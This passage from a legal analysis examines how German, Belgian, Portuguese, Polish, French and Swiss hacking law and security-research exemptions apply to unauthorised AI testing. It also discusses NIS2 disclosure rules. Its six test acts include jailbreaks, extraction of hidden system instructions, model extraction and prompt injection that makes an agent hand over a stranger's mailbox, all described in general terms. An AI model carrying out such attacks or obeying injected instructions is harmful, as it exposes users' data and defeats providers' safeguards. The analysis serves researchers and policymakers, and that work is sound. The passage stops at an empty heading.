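Finally, the person must act *without authorization*. Consent from whoever is entitled to give it rules out the offense, so a penetration test that a company orders for its own systems is legal. The ministry acknowledges that consent can be hard to arrange when several companies have rights in one system. This is common with AI products, where one company may run the model, another the app, and a third the email service that the agent reads.

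Two general rules of German criminal law have opposite effects on testers' liability. Attempting the offense in section 202a is not punishable, so a prompt injection that fails to reach any protected data is not an offense under that section. In France, an attempt carries the same penalties as the completed offense. However, German law usually treats people as acting intentionally if they recognize that something may happen and accept it. A tester who releases an agent, realizing and accepting that it may break into other people's files, could therefore be guilty. Under American law, the test is whether access was the person's conscious objective, so that tester might not be liable.

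### Jailbreaks, hidden instructions and bulk queries

The ministry's proposal does not discuss AI models, and Petersen and colleagues treat AI mainly as something that can find or create security flaws. The best guides to how the law applies to jailbreaks and prompt injection are the wording of the offense and rulings about older technology.

An ordinary jailbreak (act A) fits that wording poorly. The model writes a new answer and the provider's system sends it to the person who asked, so it is hard to say that the answer is data not meant for that person. A prosecutor could reply that the provider never wanted any user to receive dangerous instructions. But a safety refusal is meant to prevent harm rather than to protect a particular set of stored data from unauthorized people, and much of the same information may be available in a library.

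The prosecutor might instead argue that the model's weights are the protected data and that the refusal is the security measure protecting them. This argument also seems weak, because the jailbreaker gets another answer from the model but no access to its weights. Germany's constitution also bars courts from extending a criminal offense by analogy to the defendant's disadvantage. A German court would probably acquit in an act A case unless the provider had reserved the capability for verified users and the tester bypassed the verification.

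Hidden instructions (act B) are a more serious problem because, unlike a new answer, they are stored text, and the provider may have trained the model to refuse to reveal them to users. If an unencrypted password can count as special protection, an unreliable refusal might as well.

The tester's best argument is that a refusal results from an instruction to the model, not from a barrier around the text. The model has to process its hidden instructions to work, and it can repeat them at any time. If it reveals them in response to a simple question, the tester has not overcome any barrier. A separate filter that blocks answers containing the hidden text looks more like a technical lock, and evading it would be riskier.

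Model extraction (act C) should usually fall outside section 202a because each answer is meant for the customer who requested it. Working out something new from data one is allowed to have is analysis rather than access. Getting around a query limit probably doesn't change this.

Trade secret law may matter more for acts B and C. In Germany, acquiring a trade secret without permission is a crime only if the person acts to promote competition, out of self-interest, for someone else's benefit or to harm the business. German law also lets people learn secrets by studying or testing a publicly available product. A tester could argue that a chatbot open to anyone who signs up is publicly available, but the ministry thinks security research usually doesn't meet the conditions for lawful reverse engineering.

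### Bans, agents and break-ins

A tester who returns after a ban (act D) is in a better position in Germany than in France. The provider does not want this person to receive its answers, so the "not meant for" element is arguable, but an open registration page is hardly special protection. A passport check would be a more substantial barrier, and using someone else's documents to pass it would be much harder to defend. Using a false name may also lead to other charges. German courts have disagreed about whether opening an online account under an invented identity amounts to the separate offense of falsifying legally relevant data.

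In act E, the stranger's data are clearly not meant for the tester, and a password normally protects them. The tester can argue that they never interfered with the password, because the agent already had access to the account and handed the data over, much as an employee might after a convincing phone call.

A 2017 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice makes this argument look weak. The court applied section 202a to a man who had hidden malware in files that other people downloaded. The victims ran the malware themselves without knowing what it did, and it bypassed their firewalls. Prompt injection is similar because the victim's own system carries out hidden instructions. A court could distinguish the two on the ground that the agent already had permission to open the mailbox and did not have to bypass a firewall, but a tester would be unwise to rely on that.

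Section 202a was written to cover conduct like entering the provider's servers (act F). A researcher who uses a stolen key, or exploits a bug to get past a login, enters a protected system without authorization. Reading data on a server with no protection at all may not violate section 202a, although French courts might convict someone who stayed on the server after realizing that it was not meant to be open.

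### Sections 202b and 202c

Section 202b punishes people who use technical means to intercept data from a non-public transmission. It hardly applies to ordinary prompting, because the messages the tester receives are addressed to them. It could apply to someone who captured traffic between other users and a provider.

Section 202c has worried German researchers more. It covers preparing an offense under section 202a or 202b by making, obtaining or distributing passwords or similar codes, or programs whose purpose is to commit such an offense. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and prosecutors can act without the usual complaint from the victim.

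Many programs that criminals use are also standard security testing tools. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court reduced this problem by ruling that a program's purpose depends on what the person behind it intends, not on whether criminals could use it. According to the Federal Ministry of Justice, even a tool built for crime is legal to obtain if the buyer does not accept that it will be used for an offense.

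For AI testers, the risk under section 202c depends largely on the risk under section 202a. If an ordinary jailbreak is not an offense, creating a program that generates jailbreaks for testing is not preparation for one. The wording of a single prompt probably isn't a computer program. Code for stealing data through other people's agents is legally riskier to share, especially if its author expects someone to use it on real accounts. Obtaining a stolen key to enter a provider's servers could violate section 202c even before the tester uses it.

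### The 2024 reform draft

In November 2024 the justice ministry published its proposal to exempt some security research from section 202a. The proposal would have redefined "without authorization" so that access was not unauthorized if both of these conditions applied:

- the person intended to find a vulnerability or other security risk and report it to those responsible for the system, its operator, the software's manufacturer or the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI);
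- the access was necessary to find it.

The exemption would also have covered intercepting and altering data, but not computer sabotage, which the ministry thought could never be necessary for research. The same proposal would have punished especially serious violations of sections 202a and 202b, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, with up to five years in prison.

The exemption would have depended on the researcher's intention at the time of access. A researcher who meant to report a flaw but never did would have remained protected, because the ministry wanted people to be able to tell, when they acted, whether they were committing a crime. The ministry did not limit the exemption to academics or require researchers to have evidence of a flaw before they started. Nor did it require a particular reporting procedure, although planning only to publish the flaw on one's own website would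 not have been enough.

Courts would have judged intention from the circumstances. Using the company's own reporting channel would have been strong evidence of good faith, whereas breaking in just to see whether it could be done would not have qualified.

The necessity test was stricter and excluded anyone who accessed more data than they needed or could have used an equally effective, milder method. In act E, a tester who exposed a stranger's mailbox could have failed this test because they could usually have found the same flaw using two accounts of their own.

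The ministry gave asking for permission as an example of a milder method, which might have undermined much of the exemption. Petersen and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the people responsible for the products never answered researchers' requests to test them. A researcher could have argued that an unanswered request is not an equally effective way to find a flaw, but a court might not have agreed.

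The exemption also covered only security risks, so it would not have helped someone who broke through an access control to document biased or dangerous answers. The automobile club ADAC's *Überarbeitung des Computerstrafrechts* (2024) raised a similar objection on behalf of people who investigate data protection violations. This gap would have mattered less for ordinary jailbreaks, because section 202a probably does not cover them.

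### Why critics wanted more

AG KRITIS, a group of experts on critical infrastructure, objected that researchers would still face house searches, confiscated hardware and legal costs even if they won in court, according to heise online's *Civil society exerts pressure to curb hacking penalties*. The group suggested making intent to cause harm part of the offense, so that prosecutors would have to look into the researcher's motives before bringing charges.

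Petersen and colleagues also favor adding an intent requirement. It would help people who report flaws, but it could exempt too much conduct if it were the only test. Someone who reads a former partner's email out of jealousy seriously invades that person's privacy but might not intend any further harm. Austria avoids this problem by treating the aim of learning private personal data as sufficient intent. An intent requirement also wouldn't prevent every search, because police might seize a computer to find out what its owner intended.

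The Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, called the proposal blunt, according to heise online's *CCC*. One dispute concerned section 202c, which the ministry had left unchanged. The ministry reasoned that if the research itself was no longer a crime, preparing for it could not be one either. *The new cybercriminal law*, a legal commentary from heise online, argued that this might be correct but that the law should say so explicitly, because researchers were already misunderstanding it. Many researchers avoid legal risks they cannot assess, and an explicit sentence would have been easy to add.

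The ministry's figures suggest convictions of researchers are rare. German courts convicted 43 people under section 202a in 2022, and press reports indicated fewer than ten known proceedings involving security research overall. However, the statistics do not show which of those convicted were researchers, and they cannot include people who decided not to test a system or report a flaw.

### Reform in late 2026

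Germany's governing coalition collapsed two days after the ministry published its proposal. The reform never got beyond the ministry's draft, according to *Raus aus der Grauzone* (Rudl, 2026).

The coalition that took office in 2025 promised "legal certainty for IT security research". heise online's *Hacker Paragraph* reported that the justice ministry was examining how to keep that promise and would consider the comments on the old draft, but that it could not give a timeline. Claudia Plattner, the head of the BSI, has also called for reform, saying that people who point out a problem in someone's software should be thanked rather than prosecuted.

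As of August 26, 2026, Rudl still described the promise as a vague declaration of intent. That month, Petersen and colleagues proposed requiring intent to harm, amending or abolishing section 202c, and no longer counting inadequate security as special protection. The last proposal would help researchers in act B, where a provider might claim that an easily evaded refusal is special protection.

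## EU countries that shield security researchers

Germany has promised reform but not yet enacted it. Several other European countries already protect some people who look for security flaws without permission. Petersen and colleagues count seven that explicitly allow it and two more that waive prosecution under certain conditions. Belgium, Portugal and Poland have written exemptions into their laws. France lets researchers report flaws to a government agency that need not alert prosecutors. In the Netherlands, prosecutors have published a policy on when they will take no action against researchers.

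Asking for permission is often not a realistic alternative. Petersen and colleagues describe an independent researcher in the EU who asked companies if he could test their products. Only 15% replied, and about 13% allowed the tests without restrictive conditions.

### What EU law asks for

The NIS2 Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2555), the EU's main cybersecurity law, encourages but does not require member states to protect researchers. Under Article 12, each member state must choose a computer security team to coordinate vulnerability disclosure. The team acts as an intermediary between the person who reports a flaw and the company responsible if either asks, and it can negotiate when to publish the flaw. It must also accept anonymous reports. Anonymity is less useful to AI testers than to many other researchers, because a provider that learns how an attack works can often find the tester's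 account in its logs.

The directive addresses researchers' liability only in its preamble. Under Recital 60 (reproduced in Springlex, 2022), states should address researchers' potential criminal liability "to the extent possible". They are also encouraged to adopt guidelines on not prosecuting researchers and to exempt them from civil liability. Like other recitals, it isn't binding, and the directive leaves the EU's rules on hacking offenses unchanged.

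A state can set up a reporting desk without changing its criminal code and still comply with Article 12 of NIS2. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is therefore too optimistic when it says the national disclosure policies required by NIS2 ensure that ethical hackers "can remain protected" from liability.

### Belgium's exemption

Belgium needed an exemption more than most countries because a person can commit its hacking offense without bypassing a security measure. According to DLA Piper (2023), ethical hacking was illegal there until parliament created an exemption in 2023. PortSwigger's *Belgium launches nationwide safe harbor for ethical hackers* reported that Belgium's cybersecurity agency called this the first comprehensive national safe harbor in Europe. The current version is in the law of April 26, 2024, which implements NIS2.

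The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Vulnerability reporting to the CCB* sets out the conditions. A researcher must:

- act without fraudulent intent or intent to harm;
- do only what is necessary and proportionate to verify a vulnerability and report it;
- notify both the organization responsible and the center within 24 hours of discovering a potential vulnerability, and send both a full report within 72 hours;
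- publish nothing about the vulnerability without the center's agreement.

Researchers also need a written agreement before they test certain sensitive bodies, such as the police, the intelligence services and the courts.

A researcher who meets these conditions has a defense to charges of unauthorized access, copying data, intercepting communications and possessing hacking tools, among others. But the center may treat malware, phishing, social engineering, password theft and attacks that overload a system as disproportionate. A researcher who can demonstrate a flaw on a small scale must not go beyond that.

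If a company has its own disclosure policy, the researcher should normally follow it. The center will take the report if the company does not respond or its policy does not cover the system in question.

The center checks compliance together with the public prosecutor's office. A researcher who missed a deadline may therefore have given the authorities a detailed account of an offense. The German draft would have set no such deadline.

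### Portugal's exemption

Portugal's unlawful access offense is also broad. A court ruling summarized on jurisprudencia.pt held that the offense does not require misusing a password or defeating any other security mechanism, though breaking security rules makes it more serious.

Portugal published its exemption in Decree-Law 125/2025 on December 4, 2025, and the decree came into force on April 3, 2026, according to Garrigues' *New legal framework for cibersecurity*. The decree added an article to the cybercrime law. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* translates the article's title as "acts not punishable due to public interest in cybersecurity". The exemption applies to unlawful access and unlawful interception.

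*A Safer Future for Security Research* (Woolslayer, 2025) describes the main conditions. Researchers must act only to find vulnerabilities, use proportionate methods, and immediately tell the system's owner, the holder of any data involved and the national cybersecurity authority. They may not disrupt the system, damage data or copy more than necessary. The law also bans a list of techniques similar to Belgium's list. Researchers must delete any data they obtained within 10 days after the vulnerability is fixed.

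Two further conditions could cause trouble. Researchers must not violate personal data protected by data protection law, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and they may not seek financial gain beyond their normal pay, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research*. The pay condition should not be a problem for a salaried academic, but it might be for a freelancer who tests a system uninvited in the hope of a reward. Belgium is clearer about rewards, because its center accepts those that the organization explicitly agreed to in advance.

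Researchers must report their findings to the Portuguese authority even if they have the owner's consent. In VdA's *Cybersecurity law* (2025), Inês Antas de Barros, a lawyer at the firm, supported the law's aim but warned that applying it could carry risks.

### Poland's narrower rules

Petersen and colleagues call Poland's approach the most liberal of the three. In Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #137 Ethical Hacking for a Safer Internet* (2025), lawyer Carolin Kothe praised it as a "unicorn regulation" because few countries have anything similar.

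Petersen and colleagues' praise seems exaggerated. The provision they cite, Article 269b §1a of the Polish Criminal Code, exempts people who act solely to secure a system or to develop a way of securing one, but only from the offense of making or supplying hacking tools and passwords.

A separate provision, Article 269c, protects against charges for accessing a system without authorization or disrupting it. The person must act solely for the same purposes, promptly tell whoever controls the system, cause no damage and harm no public or private interest. The article does not cover the Polish offense of bypassing a safeguard to reach information meant for someone else, so a tester who defeats a real access control could still face a charge. Neither provision sets a deadline in hours or restricts publication.

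### The French reporting channel

France's hacking offenses still apply to researchers, but a 2016 law changed what happens when someone reports a vulnerability to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. French officials who learn of a crime must normally inform a prosecutor. Article L2321-4 of the Defense Code lifts this duty when someone reports a vulnerability to ANSSI in good faith. The agency must also keep the person's identity and the circumstances of the report confidential. It can then warn the company running the system.

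The protection covers the report but not the testing behind it. A provider can still identify the tester from its logs and file a complaint, and a prosecutor who learns of the case some other way can bring charges. The wording refers to someone who informs ANSSI *alone*. On a strict reading, a researcher who also tells the provider loses the protection, even though most disclosure programs expect researchers to contact the company.

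The French channel is most useful to an AI tester after act B or F, when the tester has found a leak or a way into a server and wants it fixed. It offers little to a tester who has already argued with the provider or lost an account, because the provider already knows who they are.

### Does a behavioral flaw count as a vulnerability?

Belgium copied its definition of a vulnerability from NIS2. A vulnerability is a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of an information technology product or service "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". A hosted model is clearly such a service. Mondaq's *Protecting ethical hackers under Belgian law* explains that the exemption applies even if NIS2 does not regulate the organization being tested, so it does not matter whether an AI company falls under the directive.

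It is harder to say whether a dangerous answer results from the kind of flaw these protections cover. The EU's Cybersecurity Act defines a cyber threat broadly, as any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage, disrupt or otherwise adversely affect information systems, their users and other persons. A tester could argue that a criminal who jailbreaks a model to write malware is exploiting a flaw in the service to harm other people, which fits this definition fairly well.

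NIS2 defines the security of a system as its ability to resist events that compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A model can explain how to make a poison without any of these being compromised. A court or cybersecurity agency could therefore reasonably conclude that the tester found a safety problem rather than a vulnerability.

Prompt injection that exposes private data clearly counts as a vulnerability, and a leak of hidden instructions probably does, because both involve confidentiality. Whether a jailbreak counts is arguable. Biased or false answers are the least likely to qualify, since they can cause harm without anyone exploiting anything. The Belgian rules on reporting cover *potential* vulnerabilities, which should help a researcher who honestly suspects a security flaw and turns out to be wrong, but they help less if the researcher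 was looking for bias from the start.

Portugal's exemption has the same problem, because it also requires researchers to be looking for vulnerabilities in order to improve cybersecurity. Researchers who study discrimination or political bias in models would struggle to describe their work that way.

### Acts A to F under the two exemptions

| Act | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| A: jailbreak | Exemption arguable, but perhaps unnecessary | Exemption arguable; offense doubtful |
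| B: hidden instructions | Exemption plausible | Exemption plausible |
| C: model extraction | Only a small demonstration of a security flaw | Only a small demonstration of a security flaw |
| D: return after a ban | Doubtful, especially under a false name | Doubtful, especially under a false name |
| E: another person's data | Unlikely if the victim is a stranger | Very unlikely if the victim is a stranger |
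| F: provider's servers | Plausible for a software bug, not for a stolen key | Plausible for a software bug, not for a stolen key |

Belgium punishes people for exceeding an existing authorization only if they intend to defraud or harm. A good-faith jailbreaker with a valid account (act A) therefore probably commits no hacking offense there, even without the exemption. In Portugal, the tester can argue that the provider authorized the access by selling them the account.

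Act B is riskier in Portugal. The same court ruling that did not require security measures treated access as unlawful when people without justification seek only to learn information that was not accessible to them. That could describe a tester who wants to read a system prompt, so the tester might need the exemption. The tester could then copy only as much of the text as is needed to show the leak.

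Copying a model's abilities (act C) is not a search for a vulnerability. Showing that a provider's API leaks internal details of the model could count as one, but both countries expect the researcher to stop once the leak is clear. The exemptions also do not address trade secrets.

In act D, a banned tester is an outsider and so cannot use the good-faith defense available to account holders in Belgium. The tester could claim the exemption if returning was necessary to verify a particular flaw, but not simply to continue a research program. Using a false name may also be computer forgery, a separate offense in both countries that can cover false data entered to deceive others. Neither country's exemption covers that offense.

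The rules on personal data are the main obstacle for act E. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium considers researchers who handle such data to be controllers under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with all the duties that involves. It expects them to process as little data as possible, store it securely and delete it afterwards. Exposing a stranger's data is unnecessary if the tester could have used two accounts of their own. Emailing hidden instructions to a stranger could also look like phishing.

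Both exemptions fit act F best. A researcher who finds a bug in a provider's login system, checks that it works and reports it at once is doing what lawmakers meant to protect. Both lists of unacceptable methods include stealing a key. Testing a key that the provider accidentally published is harder to classify, because the researcher didn't steal it.

### Deadlines and publication

A short deadline for reporting lets the company start fixing the flaw sooner and makes it harder for a thief who is caught to claim that a report was on the way. The Belgian center advises researchers to report before the organization starts to resist or the police begin an investigation.

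AI testing does not fit this timetable well. A team measuring how often a model gives dangerous answers may send thousands of prompts and recognize a pattern only weeks later. Because the deadline runs from the discovery of a potential vulnerability, a cautious team might have to report the first odd answer. A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. The center asks for a separate notification for each organization, so a team that tried one method on ten companies' products could owe ten notices within a day.

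Belgium's restriction on publishing is a more serious problem for academics. Petersen and colleagues put the usual international period for fixing software flaws at 45 to 90 days, after which researchers can generally expect to publish. The Belgian rules set no such limit. The center must agree to publication, and it considers the organization's position. For an ordinary software bug, it can agree once the company releases a fix. But providers often reduce a model's tendency to give harmful answers without eliminating it, so there may never be an obvious time to lift the restriction.

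The restriction is only a condition of the exemption. A jailbreaker who has committed no offense can publish without permission, but they then lose the exemption, which they would need if a court found that they had committed one.

Portugal requires researchers to keep their findings confidential throughout the process and then delete the data. These rules protect people whose information a test exposed, but they are less suitable for records of a model's answers, because other scientists may need those records to check the results.

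### Contract liability and account bans

The exemptions mainly concern criminal law. Portugal's makes certain acts "not punishable" but does not release testers from the terms they agreed to with the provider, so it leaves out most of what recital 60 suggests on civil liability.

Belgium's position on civil liability is less clear. news.belgium.be (2024) described the law as allowing people to report flaws "without fear of criminal or civil prosecution". But Article 23 of the law lists criminal offenses, and Mondaq describes it as protection from criminal prosecution. The center's guidance says that acts outside the conditions remain punishable under both criminal and civil law, which might imply that acts within them carry no civil liability. A tester sued for damages could use that argument, but it would be a weak response to a provider that closed the tester's account.

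Neither law requires a provider to keep a researcher as a customer. The Belgian center recommends that researchers identify themselves to the organization during the test where possible, to show good intentions. An AI tester who does this could be banned before finishing the test. Preventing that would require a promise from the company, an issue the EU code of practice for AI models addresses.

### Testing a provider abroad

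Most leading AI companies are American, and their servers may be in several countries. The Belgian center first describes its procedure as covering systems "located in Belgium", but elsewhere refers to products and services subject to Belgian law. It also explains that if a system is wholly or partly abroad, the procedure protects the researcher only in Belgium. This suggests that someone in Brussels who tests an American model can still rely on the exemption if charged in Belgium, but the references to location leave some doubt.

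Portugal applies its cybercrime law to acts that people physically commit in Portugal, even if the target is elsewhere. The exemption for security researchers is part of that law, so it should have the same territorial scope.

Neither exemption binds American prosecutors or protects against a lawsuit in California. De Smedt, de France and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity 2025*, warn that Belgian hackers can still face legal action under other countries' laws. An exemption at home might help a researcher resist extradition to the United States, because extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. It would not protect a researcher who traveled to the United States.

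Protection can also fail within the EU. A country that receives a European arrest warrant for a computer crime does not check whether the act is also an offense under its own law if the issuing country punishes it with a maximum of at least three years in prison. France's basic hacking offense meets this threshold. A researcher who entered a French company's server from Brussels could comply with every Belgian condition and still face a French warrant. Belgian judges could refuse to execute it because part of the conduct took place in Belgium, but they would not have to.

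### Few signs of how the exemptions work in practice

Belgium held an event called Hack The Government in 2024 under its new law, and Petersen and colleagues note that its cybersecurity center has a "Hall of Fame" for people who report flaws. Researchers are therefore using the system. But the Belgian authorities do not appear to have published how many reports involved conduct that would otherwise have been a crime, or how often researchers failed to meet the law's conditions.

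No court seems to have ruled on a researcher's claim to the Belgian exemption. Prosecutors may be dropping good-faith cases early, or cautious researchers may be avoiding work that would require the exemption. Portugal's exemption only came into force in April 2026, so the lack of rulings there is not surprising.

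## Swiss law on testing without permission

Unlike Belgium and Portugal, Switzerland has no statutory exemption for security researchers. Testers who enter a secured system without permission have to either hope that nobody files a complaint or rely on a general defense that no Swiss court appears to have applied to hacking.

*Rechtsgutachten* (Isler, Kunz and Moll, 2023) is the most detailed analysis of independent researchers' position under Swiss law. The law firm Walder Wyss wrote this opinion for the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity (NTC), a publicly funded nonprofit that sometimes tests products without being asked.

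### Article 143bis: entering a system

Article 143bis of the Swiss Criminal Code punishes anyone who uses data transmission equipment to enter someone else's data processing system without authorization, if the system is specially secured against their access. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and good motives do not prevent a conviction.

Whether a system is *someone else's* depends on who has the right to use it, not who owns the hardware. According to the law firm Étude du Ritz, courts have treated a phone, an email account and a Snapchat account as systems. Even the company that hosts a mailbox can therefore commit an offence by breaking into it.

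The intrusion has to happen over a data connection. Isler and colleagues give the example of researchers at ETH Zurich who found seven weaknesses in the messaging app Threema by studying its code and protocols, without entering anyone's system. Someone who attacks a downloaded AI model on their own computer is in a similar position.

A person *enters* a system once they are able to see its data, even if they don't read any. Getting in with a password obtained by trickery counts, as does getting in through malware that the victim unknowingly installs. Scanning a system to see which services respond is lawful preparation. A failed attempt to get past its security is punishable, though it would not be in Germany. Someone who gets in by accident and then deliberately stays does not violate Article 143bis, whereas French law punishes staying.

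The owner's consent makes the entry authorized only if it is given beforehand. Approval afterwards means only that the owner will not file a complaint.

### How courts read "specially secured"

Under Swiss law, unauthorized access is a crime only if the system has a security barrier. Switzerland added this condition, which is easy to meet, when it joined the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention. The convention itself does not require it.

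In a 2019 case before the Federal Supreme Court, a woman had found the password to her estranged husband's Gmail account in their former home and used it to read his business data and his correspondence with his lawyer. According to LawInside's *L'accès au compte Gmail de l'ex-époux grâce au mot de passe trouvé*, the court held that the account was still specially secured against her and that her access was unauthorized, although she had found the password by chance.

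LawInside also summarizes a later ruling under which owners must show that they want to keep others out, for example with a password or encryption. The protection must meet usual security standards and be reasonable to expect of the operator. This seems slightly stricter than the view of Isler and colleagues, who think even the password "1234" would be enough.

Some systems don't meet the minimum level of security. In 2001 a hacker accessed a World Economic Forum database that still had its default settings and no password. The authorities in Bern dropped the case because the database was not specially secured. Isler and colleagues would apply the same reasoning to cloud storage that a company has accidentally left open to the public.

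### Who can file a complaint

Authorities prosecute intrusion only if the victim files a complaint. The victim must do so within three months of learning both what happened and who did it. A researcher who reports a flaw to the operator under their own name therefore starts the three-month period, while an anonymous report probably does not.

There may be several victims, however. Someone who breaks into a shared cloud service may face complaints from both the operator and the customers whose areas they entered. A customer who finds out later has a separate three months to file a complaint.

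Swiss law applies to people who type their commands in Switzerland, even if the server is abroad (Gless, Petrig et al., 2014, *Country Report Switzerland*). More recent court decisions have extended it to attacks from abroad on computers in Switzerland.

### Publishing methods and tools

The second paragraph of Article 143bis covers people who pass on passwords, programs or other data when they know, or must assume, that someone will use them for an intrusion. Prosecutors can act on this offense without a complaint. The provision does not cover merely making or possessing a tool, which makes it narrower than Germany's section 202c.

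Isler and colleagues see no problem with publishing a flaw that the operator has completely fixed. If the flaw is still open, publishing working attack code is risky, even if the author has reduced it to a harmless demonstration. They consider a written description safer when readers would need considerable skill and effort to turn it into an attack. Reporting to a government agency is also safe under this paragraph. An operator's refusal to fix the flaw does not make it legal to publish everything.

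As with section 202c, the risk for AI testers depends mainly on whether the method they publish would let someone commit an intrusion.

### Other computer offenses

| Article | What it punishes | Complaint needed? | Maximum prison term | Test act it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | Obtaining specially secured data for unlawful gain | No, except within a family or household | Five years | B or F, if done for profit |
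| 144bis | Altering, deleting or disabling data | Yes, unless the damage is major | Three years; five for major damage | E or F, if the test changes data |
| 179novies | Obtaining sensitive personal data that is not open to everyone | Yes | Three years | E |

Article 143 is the most serious of these offenses, but it requires intent to make an unlawful financial gain. Isler and colleagues do not think that an institute's hope of a better reputation, and perhaps more public funding later, satisfies this requirement. A startup that steals a competitor's hidden instructions to improve its own product would be at greater risk of liability.

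Article 144bis can apply even if no security barrier protects the data. It can cover changing a password or overloading a service, even if the owner loses access only briefly. It also covers testers who recognize that a command may damage data and accept that result. A prompt injection that corrupts the stored memory of someone else's agent could therefore be an offense.

Article 179novies protects especially sensitive information, such as data on health, religion, political views or criminal proceedings. Viewing this information is enough to breach the article. Isler and colleagues advise testers who come across such data to stop exploring the flaw.

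### The necessity defense

Article 17 of the Criminal Code makes an otherwise criminal act lawful if someone commits it to save a legal interest from immediate danger. There must be no other way to avert the danger, and the interests protected must outweigh those harmed. Isler and colleagues argue that Article 17 covers most of the NTC's uninvited tests if four conditions are met.

**Immediate danger.** The danger must threaten an individual's interest, such as life, property or freedom, and not just public safety in general. The opinion relies on "computer peace", the freedom to decide who may enter one's system. It treats an undiscovered flaw as a permanent danger because an attacker could exploit it at any moment.

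Testers need concrete signs of a flaw before they start, not just an abstract possibility. The opinion gives the hypothetical example of a company that makes smart electricity meters, has been hacked before and publishes no security tests. Analysts buy a few of its meters and break into them. This gives them grounds to test the company's cloud service as well.

The test has to be the least harmful way to avert the danger. Analysts who find a flaw in a website may prove it by triggering a harmless pop-up window, but may not collect customers' card details. Isler and colleagues think testers don't have to ask permission first, because they often cannot identify everyone affected. An operator might also ignore a vague warning, or the warning might leak and attract attackers.

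The test invades the computer peace it is meant to protect. According to the opinion, the balance of interests still favors testing, because a brief, controlled intrusion is much less serious than the malicious attack it may prevent.

According to *Criminal liability of "ethical hacking"* (Isler, Kunz and Moll, 2023), the English summary of the opinion, the tests must be "solely for the purpose of remedying the threat". People who act out of curiosity, to promote themselves or to make money cannot use the defense.

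Someone who wrongly believes that a dangerous flaw exists is judged on the facts as they believed them to be, so a search that finds no flaw can still be lawful.

### Where the argument is weak

The opinion is careful, but it is a law firm's advice to a client and does not bind any court. Relying on it may not help a tester if it is wrong. The woman in the Gmail case had relied on a legal specialist's advice and had also consulted her lawyer, but the Federal Supreme Court still did not accept that she had made an excusable mistake about the law.

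A court might also find the opinion's idea of danger too broad. Almost all complex software has undiscovered flaws, so if each one counts as an immediate danger, the condition excludes very little. In 2021 the Federal Supreme Court rejected a necessity defense from climate activists who had played tennis in a bank branch. It held that climate change could harm anyone, anywhere and at any time, so the activists were not saving a particular legal interest. Isler and colleagues answer that a flaw threatens one identifiable system and its users. The difference is real, but a judge could still want evidence that an attack was likely soon.

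The requirement that there be no milder means may be harder to satisfy, because a tester can easily contact a large AI provider that has a reporting channel, even if nobody could contact all its users. A tester who had asked for permission and received no answer would have a better case than one who had never asked.

The defense is also hard to reconcile with computer peace. If computer peace means the owner's freedom to decide who enters a system, it is odd to protect it by entering against the owner's wishes. The defense is more convincing when the tester is protecting users who don't know that the system is unsafe.

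The NTC would also have an unusually strong defense. It is publicly funded, has a written procedure, and concentrates on systems that are widely used, critical, unavoidable or run by the government. A freelance researcher who hopes for a reward, or wants to become known for a clever attack, might not meet the purpose condition. Swiss courts recognize another, unwritten defense for people protecting legitimate interests, but they have seldom accepted it.

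### Could a dangerous chatbot create a necessity?

The opinion's reasoning applies well to a chatbot security flaw that exposes private conversations, because it endangers particular users and the provider can fix it once the provider knows about it.

The argument is much harder to make for behavioral flaws. If a jailbroken model explains how to make a weapon, the potential victims could be anyone, as in the climate case. A tester has a better argument if a chatbot encourages suicidal users to harm themselves, because the flaw threatens the lives of that product's users. But the tester may not be able to say which users are in danger, and a court could again find the risk too general.

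Political bias and ordinary factual errors are even less likely to qualify. They can do real harm, but they rarely put a specific person's rights in immediate danger.

Milder means are also easier to find for behavioral flaws. A tester can often document harmful answers through a normal account, so breaking into a server for that purpose would be hard to justify. Researchers studying behavioral flaws seldom need the defense anyway, because most of their work does not involve entering a secured system.

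### What the authorities tell researchers

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which became the Federal Office for Cybersecurity in 2024, has a reporting platform and rules for researchers. The rules forbid exploiting a flaw more than is needed to prove it exists, guessing passwords, and using social engineering, malware or attacks that overload a service. Following these rules helps show good faith but does not make an intrusion legal.

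The Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner (FDPIC) is more discouraging. *White hat hackers*, its 2023 information sheet for uninvited testers, explains that even looking at personal data counts as processing it. Such processing is unlawful in principle, because people did not provide their data for a hacker's test. The commissioner advises testers to follow the NCSC's recommendation to use only their own profiles, to keep any other data to a minimum, and not to go to the media before the operator has fixed the flaw.

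Reporting to the commissioner (FDPIC) also carries risks for researchers. FDPIC staff must report well-founded suspicions of offenses that prosecutors can pursue without a complaint. The office does not guarantee anonymity and can investigate the researchers themselves. But it expects few operators or users to have a real interest in suing someone who acted in good faith, kept intrusion to a minimum and disclosed nothing.

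The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, has mostly promoted invited testing. In November 2023 it adopted a report on ethical hacking that parliament had requested. NCSC's *Federal Council adopts postulate report on increasing ethical hacking* (2023) lists reporting guidelines, bug bounty programs and public security tests as ways for hackers to work legally under set conditions. The federal administration and many affiliated enterprises already used such tools. The announcement mentions no change to Article 143bis.

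Bug bounty rules can provide consent in advance. The wording that Swiss Post developed, reproduced in Swiss Cyber Storm's *Legal Safe Harbour for Swiss Bug Bounty Programs*, treats tests that follow the code of conduct as authorized access under Articles 143, 143bis and 144bis. The company also promises that if a third party takes legal action, it will tell the authorities that the tester complied. But Germann and Wicki-Birchler (2020) warn in *Hacking und Hacker im Schweizer Recht* that a company's consent may not cover employees whose sensitive data a test exposes.

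The government considered the position of people who report flaws when it proposed changes to the Information Security Act in December 2022. Its bill let the NCSC publish a flaw without the manufacturer's consent if the manufacturer did not fix it within a reasonable time. The bill also exempted NCSC staff from their duty to report crimes, so reporting to the center would be safer than reporting to the data protection commissioner. But the government explicitly decided against a safe harbor from Article 143bis. Parliament passed the amended act in 2023. Its main new requirement, that operators of critical infrastructure report cyberattacks, took effect in April 2025.

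### Acts A to F in Switzerland

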